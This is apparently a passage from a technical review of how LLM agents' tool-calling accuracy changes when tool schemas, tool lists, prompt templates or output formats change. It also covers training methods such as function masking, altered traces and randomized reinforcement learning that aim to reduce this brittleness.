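Performance also depends on which functions share a tool. In another experiment, Liu and colleagues merged all 168 functions into twelve tools. Llama-3.1-8B solved 60% of the tasks when related functions were grouped and 14% when the grouping was random. Replacing neutral names such as "group_01" with informative ones made little difference for most models.

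### Actions that take several calls

Transactions and schema discovery cause the largest losses. With schema discovery, six of the seven older models solve 3% to 29% of the tasks. The two newer models, Qwen3.5-27B and Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, solve at least 75% with either protocol.

The average task needs 2.8 native calls but about 12 in the transaction form, which creates many more opportunities for error. Length can't be the whole explanation, however, because the older Qwen2.5-32B solves 77% of the tasks with transactions, about the same as without them. An extra call isn't always harmful either, since models that can handle reference resolution do at least as well with it as with the native schema.

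A model can understand the schema and still fail these tasks. Qwen3-4B followed the transaction steps correctly for 97% of simple, isolated instructions but solved only 28% of the full tasks. Its main difficulty seems to be keeping to the procedure while it handles several actions. Tests with isolated calls are therefore poor predictors of how well a model will handle a new schema. Liu and colleagues ranked schemas much more accurately by running about 100 of the actual tasks on each, and the results had a correlation of 0.81 with the full results.

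### How stable general models are

The scores of the two closed models, GPT-6 Luna and GLM-5.3-Flash, still shift by up to 32 points depending on the schema. General models lost only about 2 points on average when PIPE renamed the actions in AgentGym, but they are evidently less stable when tools are reorganized.

Merging tools lowers Qwen3-4B's score by about 40 points even though it wasn't trained on them, so a similar drop in a fine-tuned model would be weak evidence that it had memorized its training traces. Training on several schema versions can reduce such losses, but mainly for the versions included in training.

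Merging also lowers accuracy on existing benchmarks. On BFCL's multi-turn tasks, Qwen3.5-27B's accuracy fell from 73% to 6%, although the same kind of merging lowered it by only 1 point in the simulated domains. The BFCL conditions were harsher because a program silently discarded invalid calls, so the model could not correct them. The simulated domains may therefore make new models look more robust than they would be in an application that handles errors badly.

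### The right action in the wrong form

In some of the failures with merged tools, the model chooses the right action. It calls "set_thermostat" directly, with the correct arguments, when it should have called "execute" and named "set_thermostat" as the operation. To measure how often this matters, Liu and colleagues repeated the tests with an environment that ran such calls instead of rejecting them. Adding the reported gains to the original scores gives roughly these percentages of solved tasks:

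| | Native tools | Merged, strict | Merged, wrong form accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 77 | 7 | 76 |
| Qwen3-4B | 77 | 36 | 74 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 77 | 55 | 70 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 53 | 36 | 60 |

Nearly all of the loss disappears for the two Qwen3 models. They were choosing the right actions but writing them in a form that the merged schema doesn't allow.

These calls look like the old-name calls of the trained agents in PIPE, but these models had not trained on traces from the tools. The name "set_thermostat" is still in the prompt as an allowed value of "operation", and the models treat it as a separate tool. So a model that calls a tool by its old name hasn't necessarily memorized that name in training.

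The habit is also easy to correct in these models. Adding one sentence that explained how to use the merged tool raised Qwen3-4B's score by 28 points. Restricting the model's first call to valid tool names and arguments raised its score by 29 points and raised Qwen3-30B-A3B's from 7% to 74%.

It also raised Gemma-4-12B from 0% to 50%, although accepting wrong-form calls had hardly helped that model. Gemma usually kept retrying or sending clarification requests until it ran out of turns, so it made few usable calls to accept.

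Accepting calls in the wrong form can also lower a model's score. With related functions merged into twelve tools, Qwen2.5-14B scored 13 points lower when the environment ran its invalid calls than when it rejected them. A rejection gives the model another chance, which Qwen2.5-14B often used well, unlike PIPE's trained agents.

The approach also depends on an unambiguous translation. "set_thermostat" corresponds to exactly one native function, but a name the model has invented may not. Lee and colleagues matched invented tool names to the most similar real ones and gained less than 3%. Translation is easiest when only a label differs. In *Attributing Structured-Output Gains in Function Calling*, Chen, Chen and Kong (2026) looked at 48 answers that a scorer marked wrong after they added instructions to Qwen3-14B's prompt. When the scorer accepted alternative labels such as "function_name"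 for "name", 35 of the 48 counted as correct.

### Similar tools in a longer list

Adding tools to a list leaves the existing ones unchanged but gives the model more wrong tools to choose from. In experiments by Liu and colleagues, Qwen3-4B scored 6 points lower when shown all 168 functions instead of only the relevant set.

The similarity of the added tools seems to matter more than their number. In a test from *Mem2ActBench* (2026), a model selected the right tool in 94.5% of cases when it was the only one listed. Accuracy was 93.5% with four random tools added, but fell to 69.8% with the four most similar tools. *ToolMATH* (2026) found that similar tools do the most harm in tasks that require many steps.

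Rabinovich and Anaby-Tavor (2025), in *On the Robustness of Agentic Function Calling*, created more realistic additions for 200 BFCL tasks. One model wrote requests related to the original one, and another wrote tools that could answer them. For a question about the most points scored in a single basketball game, for example, they added a tool for the most points in a career. They removed any new tool whose name, description and parameters were too similar to an existing one's, since either tool might then be correct. The average list grew from 2.7 to 5.6 tools. In a separate test, they kept the original lists and reworded the requests. The scores, in percent, include:

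| | Original | Longer list | Reworded request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 97.5 | 96.5 | 85.0 |
| DeepSeek-V2.5 | 96.5 | 95.0 | 83.5 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 96.5 | 92.5 | 82.5 |
| Granite-3.1-8B | 94.5 | 87.0 | 77.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 92.5 | 87.0 | 76.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 91.5 | 89.0 | 84.5 |
| o1-mini | 90.5 | 88.5 | 77.0 |

Longer lists lower these scores by 1 to 7.5 points. Rewording the requests lowers them much more, mostly because of how answers are scored. In one task, the scorer accepts "Miami", "Miami, Florida" or "FL" as a location. When the reworded request mentions "Miami,FL", models write "Miami, FL", which the scorer rejects. Rabinovich and Anaby-Tavor found that 70–90% of the errors with reworded requests were mismatched argument values, and they attribute most of these failures to the scorer.

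That figure doesn't apply to the longer lists, where they consider the failures genuine. When asked for Manchester United's ranking in the Premier League, one model called a new tool that returns the whole league table, instead of the original tool that returns one team's position. For most models, calling the wrong function accounts for between a quarter and a half of the new failures. Wrong argument values account for a similar or larger share, but the same strict scorer judged them, so a few could be differences in wording.

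The losses are also small in absolute terms. Qwen2.5-72B's drop of 1 point is a net loss of two tasks, and the longer lists sometimes led models to solve tasks they had failed before. The original lists contained mostly unrelated tools, so these models had little practice with a familiar list to rely on. The results are best explained by the ordinary difficulty of choosing between similar tools.

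### Three kinds of interface drift

Chattopadhyay, Halder and Roy (2026), in *Robust Function Calling for LLM Agents Under Interface Drift*, compared distractor tools with two milder changes that often happen as software develops. On the weather tool, the three would look like this:

- The description gains an outdated example that still uses an old parameter name.
- The parameter "location" becomes "place".
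- A distractor with a similar description, such as a tool for past temperatures, joins the list.

They tested Qwen3.5-9B on 300 dialogues from DICE-BENCH, in which the details of a request are scattered across a conversation between several people. The accuracies, in percent, were:

| Change | Original | Changed | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptions only | 76.0 | 74.7 | 1.3 |
| Parameters only | 76.7 | 76.0 | 0.7 |
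| Distractor only | 75.7 | 71.0 | 4.7 |
| All three | 76.3 | 71.3 | 5.0 |

The distractor alone causes almost as large a drop as all three changes together. The other two drops are too small to be evidence of harm, since the original score varies by a point between runs.

But the setup of the comparison makes this result more likely. Each dialogue originally came with only one tool, so the model didn't have to choose between tools until the distractor was added. Until then, it could ignore an uninformative description or an outdated example and still call the right tool. Changes to descriptions might do more harm in a longer list, where the model needs them to tell tools apart.

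Chattopadhyay and colleagues also tested 200 single-turn BFCL tasks with heavier changes, including three distractors. Qwen3.5-9B scored 58.0% after the changes and failed 45 tasks it had solved with the original interface. GPT-4o-mini was much less affected, with its score falling from 86.5% to 84.0%.

### Checking and repairing a call

The researchers then tried to recover the lost accuracy without training the model. Their method, SchemaShield-Lite, works in four steps:

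1. The model writes a call using the changed interface.
2. A validator, which is ordinary code, checks that the tool is on the list, that the required arguments are present and that their structure fits the schema. If it finds no errors, the call goes ahead.
3. If the call has no tool name, the model chooses again from the listed tools.
4. The model receives the request, the current definition of the chosen tool, its invalid call and a list of the errors. It then writes one corrected call, restricted to that tool if the model's provider supports this.

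With this method, Qwen3.5-9B's accuracy on the changed BFCL tasks rose from 58.0% to 80.5%. The method recovered 33 of the 45 tasks that the changes had broken and solved 12 others that the model had failed even with the original interface. On DICE-BENCH, accuracy rose from 71.7% to 81.3%. On the tasks that the model had originally solved, the repairs didn't break any correct calls.

The improvement evidently came from the specific error messages and the restriction to one tool, not just from a second attempt. In a separate BFCL run that started from 59.0%, repeating the same prompt gave 61.0%, and telling the model that its call was invalid and listing the tool names gave 62.5%. The full method reached 79.5%.

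The method needs a model that can at least name a tool. Llama-4-Scout often left the name out, even when asked to choose again, and improved only from 63.5% to 66.5%. Repairs also take time and money. They were needed for 32% of BFCL tasks and used about half as many tokens as all the first attempts combined.

### Errors that pass validation

The validator can't detect a call that fits the schema but does the wrong thing. After the changes, 22 of Qwen3.5-9B's 85 wrong calls on DICE-BENCH passed validation, as did 11 of its 84 wrong calls on BFCL. Only two of these 33 calls came from tasks that the model had solved with the original interface, and both had a wrong argument value.

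Of the 22 DICE-BENCH tasks that the changes broke, 20 had invalid or incomplete calls, and the method repaired 19. Complete calls to the distractor would have passed validation, so the distractor seems to have led the model to leave out necessary parts of the call more often than to choose the wrong tool. This casts doubt on the researchers' explanation that distractors cause harm by confusing the model about which tool to use.

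Other interface changes would produce more errors that the validator misses. The call that returned the whole Premier League table was valid, and so are calls to a familiar tool whose description now gives it a different purpose. Catching these errors requires checking each call against the user's request as well as the schema. The repair step could also complete a faulty call to a malicious tool, so Chattopadhyay and colleagues recommend checking where new tools come from before adding them.

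## Changed prompt templates and output formats

A tool-calling model can fail when the prompt template or output format changes, even if the tools and their schemas stay the same. Templates and formats differ between model families, hosting services and test suites, so a model fine-tuned with one may end up running with another. It may then misread the prompt, or choose the right call but write it in a form that the application doesn't recognize.

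### One call in two formats

ChatML is a layout that Qwen and many other open models use. Harmony is the layout OpenAI designed for its open gpt-oss models. Based on the comparison in *ChatML vs Harmony* and a weather example in *OpenAI harmony 响应格式*, a Chinese version of OpenAI's guide, a question about the temperature in London would be laid out roughly like this:

| | ChatML, as Qwen uses it | Harmony |
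|---|---|---|
| Tool definitions | in the system message, between tags | in a separate "developer" message |
| Reasoning | between a pair of "think" tags | in its own channel |
| Name of the chosen tool | in the body of the call | in the header, as the message's recipient |
| Arguments | in the body, under "arguments" | the whole body |

Without their special tokens, the two calls are:

```
ChatML    body:          {"name": "get_current_temperature",
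                          "arguments": {"location": "London"}}

Harmony   channel:       commentary
          recipient:     functions.get_current_temperature
          content type:  json
          body:          {"location": "London"}
```

Both calls invoke the same tool with the same argument. But a parser written for the first format would look for "name" in the body of the harmony call and find only a location. A parser written for harmony would find no recipient in the first call and treat it as an answer to the user. Either way, the function never runs, and a benchmark would count the task as failed.

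### Where a mismatch does harm

Rejected calls are the easiest mismatch to detect, because the correct call is visible in the model's raw output. Problems in the prompt are harder to trace. A special token is a single entry in the model's vocabulary, and the model learns its meaning only from training. If a template contains a marker that isn't in the vocabulary, the software splits it into ordinary characters, so the model receives stray punctuation where a turn should begin. If the marker is in the vocabulary but never appeared in training, it gives the model almost no information.

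A changed template can also move the tool definitions. A model can in principle use definitions anywhere in the prompt, but one trained only with them in the system message may make less use of them elsewhere. This effect is hard to measure separately because a template that moves the definitions usually also changes the markers and the call syntax.

OpenAI trained the gpt-oss models on the harmony format and warns in its documentation that they "will not work correctly" without it. Hosting services normally apply the format automatically, so most developers never see it. OpenAI gives no accuracy figures with the warning, but it suggests that even a capable general model can depend heavily on the template it was trained with.

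The hosting service also has to translate the model's output. LiveKit, which makes software for voice agents, says that if the service has no parser for a model's format, a call such as "call:get_weather{…}" reaches the application as an ordinary message, and the agent reads it aloud to the user. LiveKit's own framework doesn't search messages for calls, because supporting every model family's syntax there would be fragile.

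Translation can also fail partway through a task. In a forum post titled *Harmony Response Format sometimes outputted when using gpt-oss-120b as an Agent*, a developer reports that an agent works well on questions that need a couple of tool calls, but on questions that need about five or more, it eventually outputs a raw harmony call, which the software treats as the final answer. Earlier calls in the same run succeeded, so the service evidently had a working parser. The model may have written a slightly malformed header, or the parser may have mishandled a valid one. In a benchmark, this failure would look like an agent stopping early on long tasks. We can't tell from one user's report how common the problem is.

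Red Hat recommends that the software running a model recognize each model family's native format and accept small variations, such as "parameters" in place of "arguments". It also warns that a model update can silently break a parser. The same model could therefore get different scores from two hosting services. When a fine-tuned model fails after its template changes, its raw output is the first thing to check before concluding that it memorized its training format.

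### JSON calls and Python scripts

General models can gain or lose many points when only the format changes. Patel, Sen and colleagues (2026), in *The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling*, gave 14 models from OpenAI and Anthropic the same 309 BFCL tasks in two forms. In one, the models received JSON definitions and wrote JSON calls. In the other, they received the tools as Python functions and wrote a short script, which for the weather question would contain a line like this:

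```
print(json.dumps(get_current_temperature(location="London")))
```

A program ran the script and compared the printed calls with the correct ones. Eleven of the 14 models did at least as well with scripts as with JSON. These are some of the scores, in percent, with error margins of about 4 to 5.5 points:

| | JSON calls | Python scripts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 81.9 | 55.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 81.9 | 62.1 |
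| GPT-5-nano | 66.7 | 68.3 |
| GPT-5 | 71.5 | 76.1 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 79.3 | 55.0 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 72.2 | 82.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 80.9 | 87.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 84.8 | 84.8 |

The three large losses came from a simple formatting error. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4-mini often wrote a backslash and the letter "n" where the script needed a line break. Python rejects such a script, so the task scored zero even if every call was right. Most applications would return the error to the model and let it try again, but this test did not.

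Patel and colleagues conclude that newer generations of models handle scripts better, and suggest that newer training data fixed the line-break error. The models' release dates don't fit this well. GPT-5.4-mini makes the error, but it came out in March 2026, seven months after GPT-5 and GPT-5-nano, which do better with scripts than with JSON.

The error also depends on the task. In a separate test with 52 tasks requiring a chain of calls, GPT-4.1 fell from 98.1% with JSON to 40.4% with scripts. Patel and colleagues attribute the drop to the tasks needing scripts of several lines, but GPT-4o lost only 6 points on the same tasks and GPT-5.4-mini gained 4. A model that fails with a format in one test may therefore handle it well in another.

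JSON has weaknesses too. Claude Sonnet 5 stopped making calls when a request needed more than about 70 at once, but it could write a script for 100. GPT-5.6-Sol's JSON score is almost 10 points below that of GPT-4o, a much older model, but its score with scripts is about the same as GPT-4o's with JSON. GPT-5.6-Sol is unlikely to be worse at choosing tools, so the JSON scores probably also reflect how well each model's style of answering suits the format and the scorer.

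*Natural Language Tools* (2025) reports even larger gains from having models name the tools they want in ordinary language instead of making structured calls. Open models improved by 26.1 points and leading closed models by 10.6. However, the method also separates choosing a tool from writing the reply, so the change in format may account for only part of the gain.

BFCL's fourth version includes a separate test of format sensitivity, which EvalScope lists alongside web search and memory. It doesn't seem to affect the overall score, since the other categories account for 100% of the weight. A developer who plans to use a different format therefore can't rely on a model's overall rank. Such a test is easier to run on models that receive their tools in an ordinary prompt, because the provider controls the layout in a built-in function-calling interface.

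### Layout changes outside tool use

Some general models are sensitive to layout even when no tools are involved. Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, tested eight models on six multiple-choice benchmarks and changed the questions in ways that kept the correct answer the same. One group of changes added five spaces, quotation marks or line breaks at the beginning and end of the prompt. Another paraphrased the question. The table gives the drop in points for the most harmful change in each group, averaged over the six benchmarks:

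| | Padding | Paraphrasing |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.8 | 5.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1.9 | 0.4 |
| Qwen3-32B | 5.4 | 0.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 16.5 | 0.6 |
| Qwen3-4B | 7.2 | 1.2 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 6.7 | 0.9 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 10.5 | 0.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 21.6 | 0.0 |

A few meaningless characters harm the open models far more than new wording does. Larger models are only slightly more robust, but Qwen3-8B loses more than twice as much as Qwen3-4B. New wording harms GPT-5 more than meaningless characters do, though GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning, which may have made it less robust than usual.

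The drops are larger than a typical change would cause because they reflect the worst change in each group. The scoring may also contribute to them. The models had to put the letter of their answer between two tags, and the scoring program ignored everything else. If the padding made a model omit the tags, a correct answer would count as wrong, much like a correct tool call in the wrong format.

A new chat template changes more than a few characters. In a test with Qwen3-8B, Romanou and colleagues found that combining two changes usually made the loss worse, in some cases up to about 45%, and that the order of the changes mattered. The test didn't change the chat template, so this figure doesn't predict the effect on tool calling. But developers often fine-tune open models of this size, and some of these models are evidently sensitive to layout even before training on traces.

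### Agent-FLAN's attempt to separate format from reasoning

Trace fine-tuning could still make this sensitivity worse, since most collections of traces use a single format. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024) argued in *Agent-FLAN* that this was a flaw in the training data of the time. Most traces followed the ReAct format, which splits each step into a "Thought", an "Action" and an "ActionInput", often with the input in JSON. A model trained on them had to learn the labels and the reasoning together, from text that looked little like the conversations it had already been trained on.

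Chen and colleagues' main evidence is the training loss, which quickly fell to 0.04 on formatted data (a typical probability of about 96% for each correct token) while the loss on ordinary content was still 0.54 (about 58%). They conclude that the model overfits to the format and fails to learn the reasoning. But labels like "Thought:" are the same in every trace, so any model should soon predict them almost perfectly, whether or not it learns the rest. The two curves also come from different datasets, one of tool use and one of general instructions.

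The remedy has four parts:

1. Chen and colleagues rewrote most of the traces as conversations, with inserted prompts that ask for the parts of a call. The assistant doesn't write these prompts, so they don't count towards the loss, and the model isn't trained to reproduce their formatting.
2. They kept 10% of the data in the ReAct format and added 2,000 examples that ask for answers in ReAct or JSON, so that the model could still use these formats on request.
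3. They gave more weight to reasoning than to choosing tools or filling in arguments, since the model learned to choose tools and fill in arguments faster.
4. They added examples in which the model should not call a tool, either because none is available or because the user is only making conversation.

The conversational format raised the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2's score on T-Eval, a test of tool use, from 61.8 to 64.9. It also nearly doubled the training text, from 19.2 to 37.3 million tokens. The extra text doesn't explain the improvement, because the reweighted version reached 66.3 with only 18.1 million tokens.

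Chen and colleagues also measured how often a model wrote ReAct labels when it should have given a plain answer. This is a fairly direct test of whether a training format leaks into other situations:

| | Plain answers with ReAct labels (%) |
|---|---|
| Llama 2, no agent training | 21.7 |
| Trained on ordinary traces | 18.1 |
| Agent-FLAN without the no-tool examples | 15.6 |
| Agent-FLAN | 9.9 |

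The untrained model makes this mistake most often, so training on ordinary traces can't have created the habit here. The no-tool examples account for most of Agent-FLAN's further improvement, which suggests that models need examples of when not to use a format as well as how to use it. Other training can make a model worse, however. On the same benchmark, the earlier agent FireAct scored 40.4 overall, compared with 78.7 for untrained Llama 2.

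None of these tests presents the same task in two formats, so they don't show whether Agent-FLAN tolerates a new format. The AgentRefine experiment gives some reason to doubt that it does. In that experiment, a Llama 3 model trained on Agent-FLAN's traces lost most of its accuracy after a small change to a few household commands. Removing the fixed labels evidently didn't stop the model from depending on the exact wording of the commands.

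The remedy may also have a drawback. Agent-FLAN solved no tasks in AgentBench's version of ALFWorld, which expects the labels "THOUGHT" and "ACTION". Only a tenth of its training traces used a format of that kind, so it may have been trained on too few examples with such labels. Nobody has tested this explanation, for instance by accepting the model's answers without the labels.

### A renamed key and a reworded result

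In the OpenAgent sandbox, changes of format did almost no harm to a fine-tuned model. Lv and colleagues made two of them. The first renamed the key that holds a call's arguments, from "args" to "arguments". The second changed how the tools return results, so that

```
{"location": "116.350646,40.222574"}
```

became

```
{location is 116.350646,40.222574}
```

The accuracies, in percent, were:

| Training | Unchanged | Renamed key | Reworded result |
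|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.3 | 31.8 | 29.3 |
| Supervised, 200 steps | 65.6 | 76.6 | 74.8 |
| Supervised, 800 steps | 82.3 | 81.6 | 82.2 |
| Reinforcement, 280 steps | 91.4 | 92.4 | 90.5 |

After 800 steps, the supervised model retains 99.2% of its accuracy with the renamed key, a net loss of six of the 880 tasks, and 99.9% with the reworded result, a net loss of one. It loses far more accuracy when a single tool receives a random identifier.

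Lv and colleagues conclude that both kinds of training produce models that are robust to simple format changes. That is true of these two changes, but both are very easy to handle. The prompt gives the new key, "arguments", and includes an example of a complete call that uses it. The sandbox models had probably also been trained on this key already, because they started from Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen's own call format uses it.

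If the models were trained with the system prompt printed in the paper, the key in the sandbox was not new to them. The paper gives that prompt for both training and testing, and it already specifies "name" and "arguments", although the paper's examples of the original format use "tool" and "args".

It is also unclear whether the models used the new key, because Lv and colleagues report the rate of invalid calls for their renaming tests but not for this one. If the environment accepted both keys, as Red Hat recommends for real systems, a model that ignored the change would have scored just as well.

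The reworded result tests something different because the model only has to read it, so a habit of writing calls in a particular way can't interfere. The model can still copy the coordinates, which appear next to the word "location". Lv and colleagues say this test covers Markdown tables and raw text logs, which would be harder to read, but their published examples show only the small change above.

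After 200 steps, the supervised model scores 9 to 11 points higher with either change than without it, much as it did with the changed price rules. Some other difference in the prompts probably raised the scores here too, and it could hide a small drop in score at later checkpoints.

A more demanding test would use a format that the base model doesn't already know, reject the old format and count how often the model still writes the old one. The Sokoban experiment, in which the supervised models failed completely, came close to this. But there the command was the model's entire answer, whereas a renamed key is a small part of a call.

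PIPE's changes to output labels are closer in size to the change in OpenAgent, and they lowered AgentLM-13B's ALFWorld score by a quarter. Small format changes can therefore hurt performance substantially, at least when the model has a strong habit of using the old label.

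## Training on varied interfaces

Researchers have tried to make fine-tuned models less dependent on particular wording by varying the interface during training. Some hide names, some add altered traces, and others rotate between several versions of a schema. These methods usually improve accuracy on the kinds of change in the training data, but often help much less with other kinds.

### Hiding names in Hammer

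Function masking, the method behind the Hammer models, replaces names with random strings. Lin, Wen and colleagues (2024), in *Hammer*, an earlier version of their paper on masking, make four changes to a training example:

1. A random string replaces each function name.
2. Another random string replaces each parameter name.
3. A random value replaces each default value and also appears in the parameter's description.
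4. The correct answer changes to match the new strings.

A masked example for the weather tool could look like this:

```
name:         "q7RkZ"
description:  "Returns the temperature in a city right now."
parameters:   "xB2"  City name, e.g. Oslo
              "m0T"  Scale for the reading
answer:       {"name": "q7RkZ", "arguments": {"xB2": "London"}}
```

Memorizing "q7RkZ" wouldn't help with other examples. To predict the answer, the model has to find the right description and copy the string that belongs to it.

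Lin and colleagues tested how many examples to mask by training Qwen2-1.5B on the Seal-Tools data for one epoch with different shares of the examples masked, such as a third. Masking a very large share lowered the model's score on Seal-Tools but raised it on another benchmark, API-Bank. Because the model trained for just one epoch, the lower score may only mean that it was learning more slowly.

Lin and colleagues trained the final models on xLAM's 60,000 examples plus 7,500 new ones in which the right function is missing and the correct answer is to make no call. They added these because training a model to choose functions made it worse at detecting when none of them fits. In a test with 10,000 examples, the best balance between the two abilities came when about 10% of the examples were of this kind.

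The full recipe improved every base model they tried. These are average scores for complete calls over five test sets, using F1, a measure that counts both missed and wrong items:

| Base model | Before | After Hammer's training | xLAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B | 52.7 | 66.2 | |
| Qwen2-7B | 59.8 | 76.2 | |
| DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B | 19.8 | 70.9 | 66.8 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-7B | 45.7 | 74.9 | 67.7 |

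Most of these gains probably come from ordinary tool-use training. The comparison with xLAM is more informative, because xLAM also starts from DeepSeek-Coder and uses the same 60,000 examples without masking. Models trained with Hammer's recipe score 4 to 7 points higher, but the recipe also includes the no-call examples and may differ in other details.

The 7B DeepSeek model scores 93.2 on Seal-Tools when trained with Hammer's recipe, so xLAM's weak result there can't be due to its base model. Since Qwen2-7B also did well without masking, some other detail of xLAM's training seems responsible. The test with hidden names remains better evidence for masking than the Seal-Tools results.

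### Adding altered traces

Masking changes only the tool list and the answer. PAFT, which Lv and colleagues developed for their OpenAgent sandbox, also changes what happens during a task. Its training set is

$$\mathcal{D}_{\text{PAFT}} = (1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{D}_{\text{clean}} \;\cup\; \alpha\cdot\mathcal{G}(\mathcal{D}_{\text{clean}})$$

where 𝒟<sub>clean</sub> contains ordinary traces and 𝒢 alters them. With the default α of 0.3, 30% of the traces are altered, in one of three ways:

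- **Names and documentation:** another model rewrites them with synonyms or inserts meaningless additions.
- **Feedback:** partway through a task, a result announces that a tool or value is out of date, and the trace continues with a corrected call.
- **Dead ends:** a necessary tool fails with no alternative, and the trace ends with a refusal.

Training is otherwise the same as for the ordinary supervised model. The table shows the change in accuracy on three difficult tests after 800 steps, as a percentage of the baseline on unchanged tasks. The last column shows the percentage of impossible tasks that the model refused.

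| Training data | Trap | Redirection to another tool | Reversed tool order | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary traces | −50.4 | −45.3 | −28.0 | 0.2 |
| PAFT, α = 0.2 | −6.9 | −7.7 | −15.8 | 90.4 |
| PAFT, α = 0.3 | −4.1 | −5.3 | −9.8 | 99.6 |
| PAFT, α = 0.4 | −5.3 | −7.8 | −11.1 | 96.4 |
| Names and documentation only | −14.9 | −34.2 | −10.6 | 2.1 |
| Feedback only | −30.1 | −3.2 | −27.0 | 1.7 |
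| Dead ends only | −38.9 | −36.5 | −31.7 | 99.2 |

PAFT removes most of the loss in the trap, so supervised training doesn't inevitably make a model follow old names. Altering names and documentation helps most, but the other two components also help, even though they aren't meant to change names or descriptions. Perhaps any variation in the traces makes the model attend more closely to the prompt.

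Two of the tests closely resemble the training data, because the feedback component trains the model to follow a redirection and the dead-end component trains it to refuse after a fatal error. Lv and colleagues generated the altered traces without using the exact variations in the tests, but the kinds of change are the same. Reversing the order in which tools must run is a better test of transfer, because none of the three components reverses that order. Training on altered names and documentation alone reduces the loss on this test from 28.0% to 10.6%.

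After 200 steps, PAFT shows a gain of 28.6% on the trap. Since a misleading tool can't make the tasks easier, the baseline is probably the ordinary supervised model at the same step, which scored only 65.6% on unchanged tasks. If so, the PAFT model solves about 84% of the trap tasks after 200 steps and 79% after 800, so it too becomes slightly more vulnerable with longer training.

### Randomized reinforcement learning

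ToolRL-DR applies a similar idea to reinforcement learning. It borrows from domain randomization in robotics, where a robot practices in simulations with varied friction, lighting and other conditions so that the real world is less likely to be unfamiliar. Zhou and colleagues took an existing recipe for training Qwen2.5-3B and replaced its roughly 4,000 examples with altered ones. They drew these evenly from 16 of the 22 kinds of change in AgentRobustBench, leaving out the six runtime errors. A second version kept about half of the examples unaltered. The accuracies, in percent, were:

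| | Ordinary reinforcement | Half altered | All altered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original tasks | 63.8 | 65.8 | 64.3 |
| Typos and rewording | 61.8 | 60.9 | 63.4 |
| Duplicate or similar tools | 49.5 | 50.6 | 49.6 |
| Cost and speed notes | 18.8 | 29.5 | 31.2 |
| Runtime errors | 32.3 | 42.6 | 41.2 |
| All changes together | 40.4 | 46.1 | 46.3 |

Training on a kind of change evidently doesn't guarantee better accuracy on it. Six of the 16 kinds add duplicate or similar tools, yet accuracy with such tools barely changed. Zhou and colleagues suspect that the model is too small to do better.

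Accuracy improved most on the cost and speed tests. To measure how much of this gain came from direct practice, Zhou and colleagues trained another model without any cost or speed examples. Its accuracy on those tests rose from 18.8% to 23.0%, compared with 30.3% when a training set of the same size included such examples. More than a third of the gain therefore came from training on other kinds of change. However, a third of these tests use the questionable answer key for abbreviated names, so some of the direct practice may have taught the model to match that key.

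The gain on runtime errors is more surprising, since the model wasn't trained on them. Zhou and colleagues attribute it to the model retrying more often. Out of 1,194 cases, the number in which it made no further call fell from 380 to about 240, while wrong calls rose from 428 to about 462. But Qwen2.5-3B scored 37.1% on these tests before any reinforcement learning, so about half of the 9-point gain only restores an ability that the ordinary training recipe had weakened.

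### One schema or several

Liu and colleagues' comparison of supervised and reinforcement training is better controlled, because both methods use the same 2,000 requests and the same starting model, Qwen3-4B. For supervised training, a program wrote the correct sequence of calls for each request. In reinforcement learning, the model wrote its own calls and earned a reward for the right actions. Some runs used only the original schema, while others rotated through seven versions, including the original, a single merged tool and the three protocols that spread an action over several calls.

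Liu and colleagues' baselines were the two remedies that had helped with merged tools: a short instruction on how to use the schema, and constrained decoding, which keeps the first call valid. The table gives the untrained model's success rate and how many points each method changed it by. Training results are averages of three runs.

| Schema | Untrained (%) | Instruction | Constrained first call | Supervised, original only | Supervised, mixed | Reinforcement, original only | Reinforcement, mixed |
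|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 77 | | 0 | +2 | −8 | +5 | +4 |
| All functions in one tool | 36 | +28 | +29 | +11 | +34 | +11 | +43 |
| Twelve tools, grouped by topic | 66 | +1 | −2 | −26 | 0 | +5 | +5 |
| No descriptions | 78 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −10 | +4 | +3 |
| Transaction | 28 | +6 | −11 | −10 | +23 | +2 | +34 |
| Reference resolution | 77 | +3 | +7 | −13 | −4 | +6 | +11 |
| Schema discovery | 7 | +45 | +2 | −5 | +67 | +6 | +68 |

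A baseline that requires no training is to tell the model to look up the available functions before calling them and not to guess argument names. This raises its success with schema discovery from 7% to 52% but helps little with transactions. Constraining the first call helps mainly when all functions share one tool.

When the training data contains only the original schema, neither supervised training nor reinforcement learning fixes the failures on the hardest schemas. Both do with mixed data, but supervised training also lowers accuracy on several schemas that already worked, while reinforcement learning doesn't lower it on any of them.

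The losses from supervised training vary greatly between runs. Over four runs with mixed data, success on the original schema ranged from 42% to 84%, so training can badly damage a model or improve it, depending on the run. The wording of the training requests also matters. In a separate experiment on four domains outside the training data, training on 1,000 traces gave an average success rate of 57% with requests that a program had written from templates and 71% with natural rewordings of the same requests. The main comparison used the template versions, so more natural wording might have reduced the losses.

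In reinforcement learning, developers often add a penalty that keeps the trained model close to its starting point. In an earlier experiment with six schemas, even a weak penalty reduced success with schema discovery from 75% to 25%. Reinforcement learning also depends on the environment rejecting invalid calls. When Liu and colleagues trained a model only on transactions, its success with schema discovery, which was not part of the training, rose to 49%. When the environment ran the invalid calls, success stayed at about 8%. The explanation in the error message made no difference.

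### Transfer to new schemas

Liu and colleagues conclude that training repairs a schema only if the training data includes it. Their most direct test is a supervised run on seven changes, followed by tests on schemas that the model had not seen:

| Test schemas | Change in success (points) |
|---|---|
| The changes used in training | +14.6 |
| New combinations of those changes | +8.8 |
| A stronger version of one of them | +11.2 |
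| New kinds of change to single tools or groups | −2.4 |
| New structures for whole classes of tools | +1.2 |

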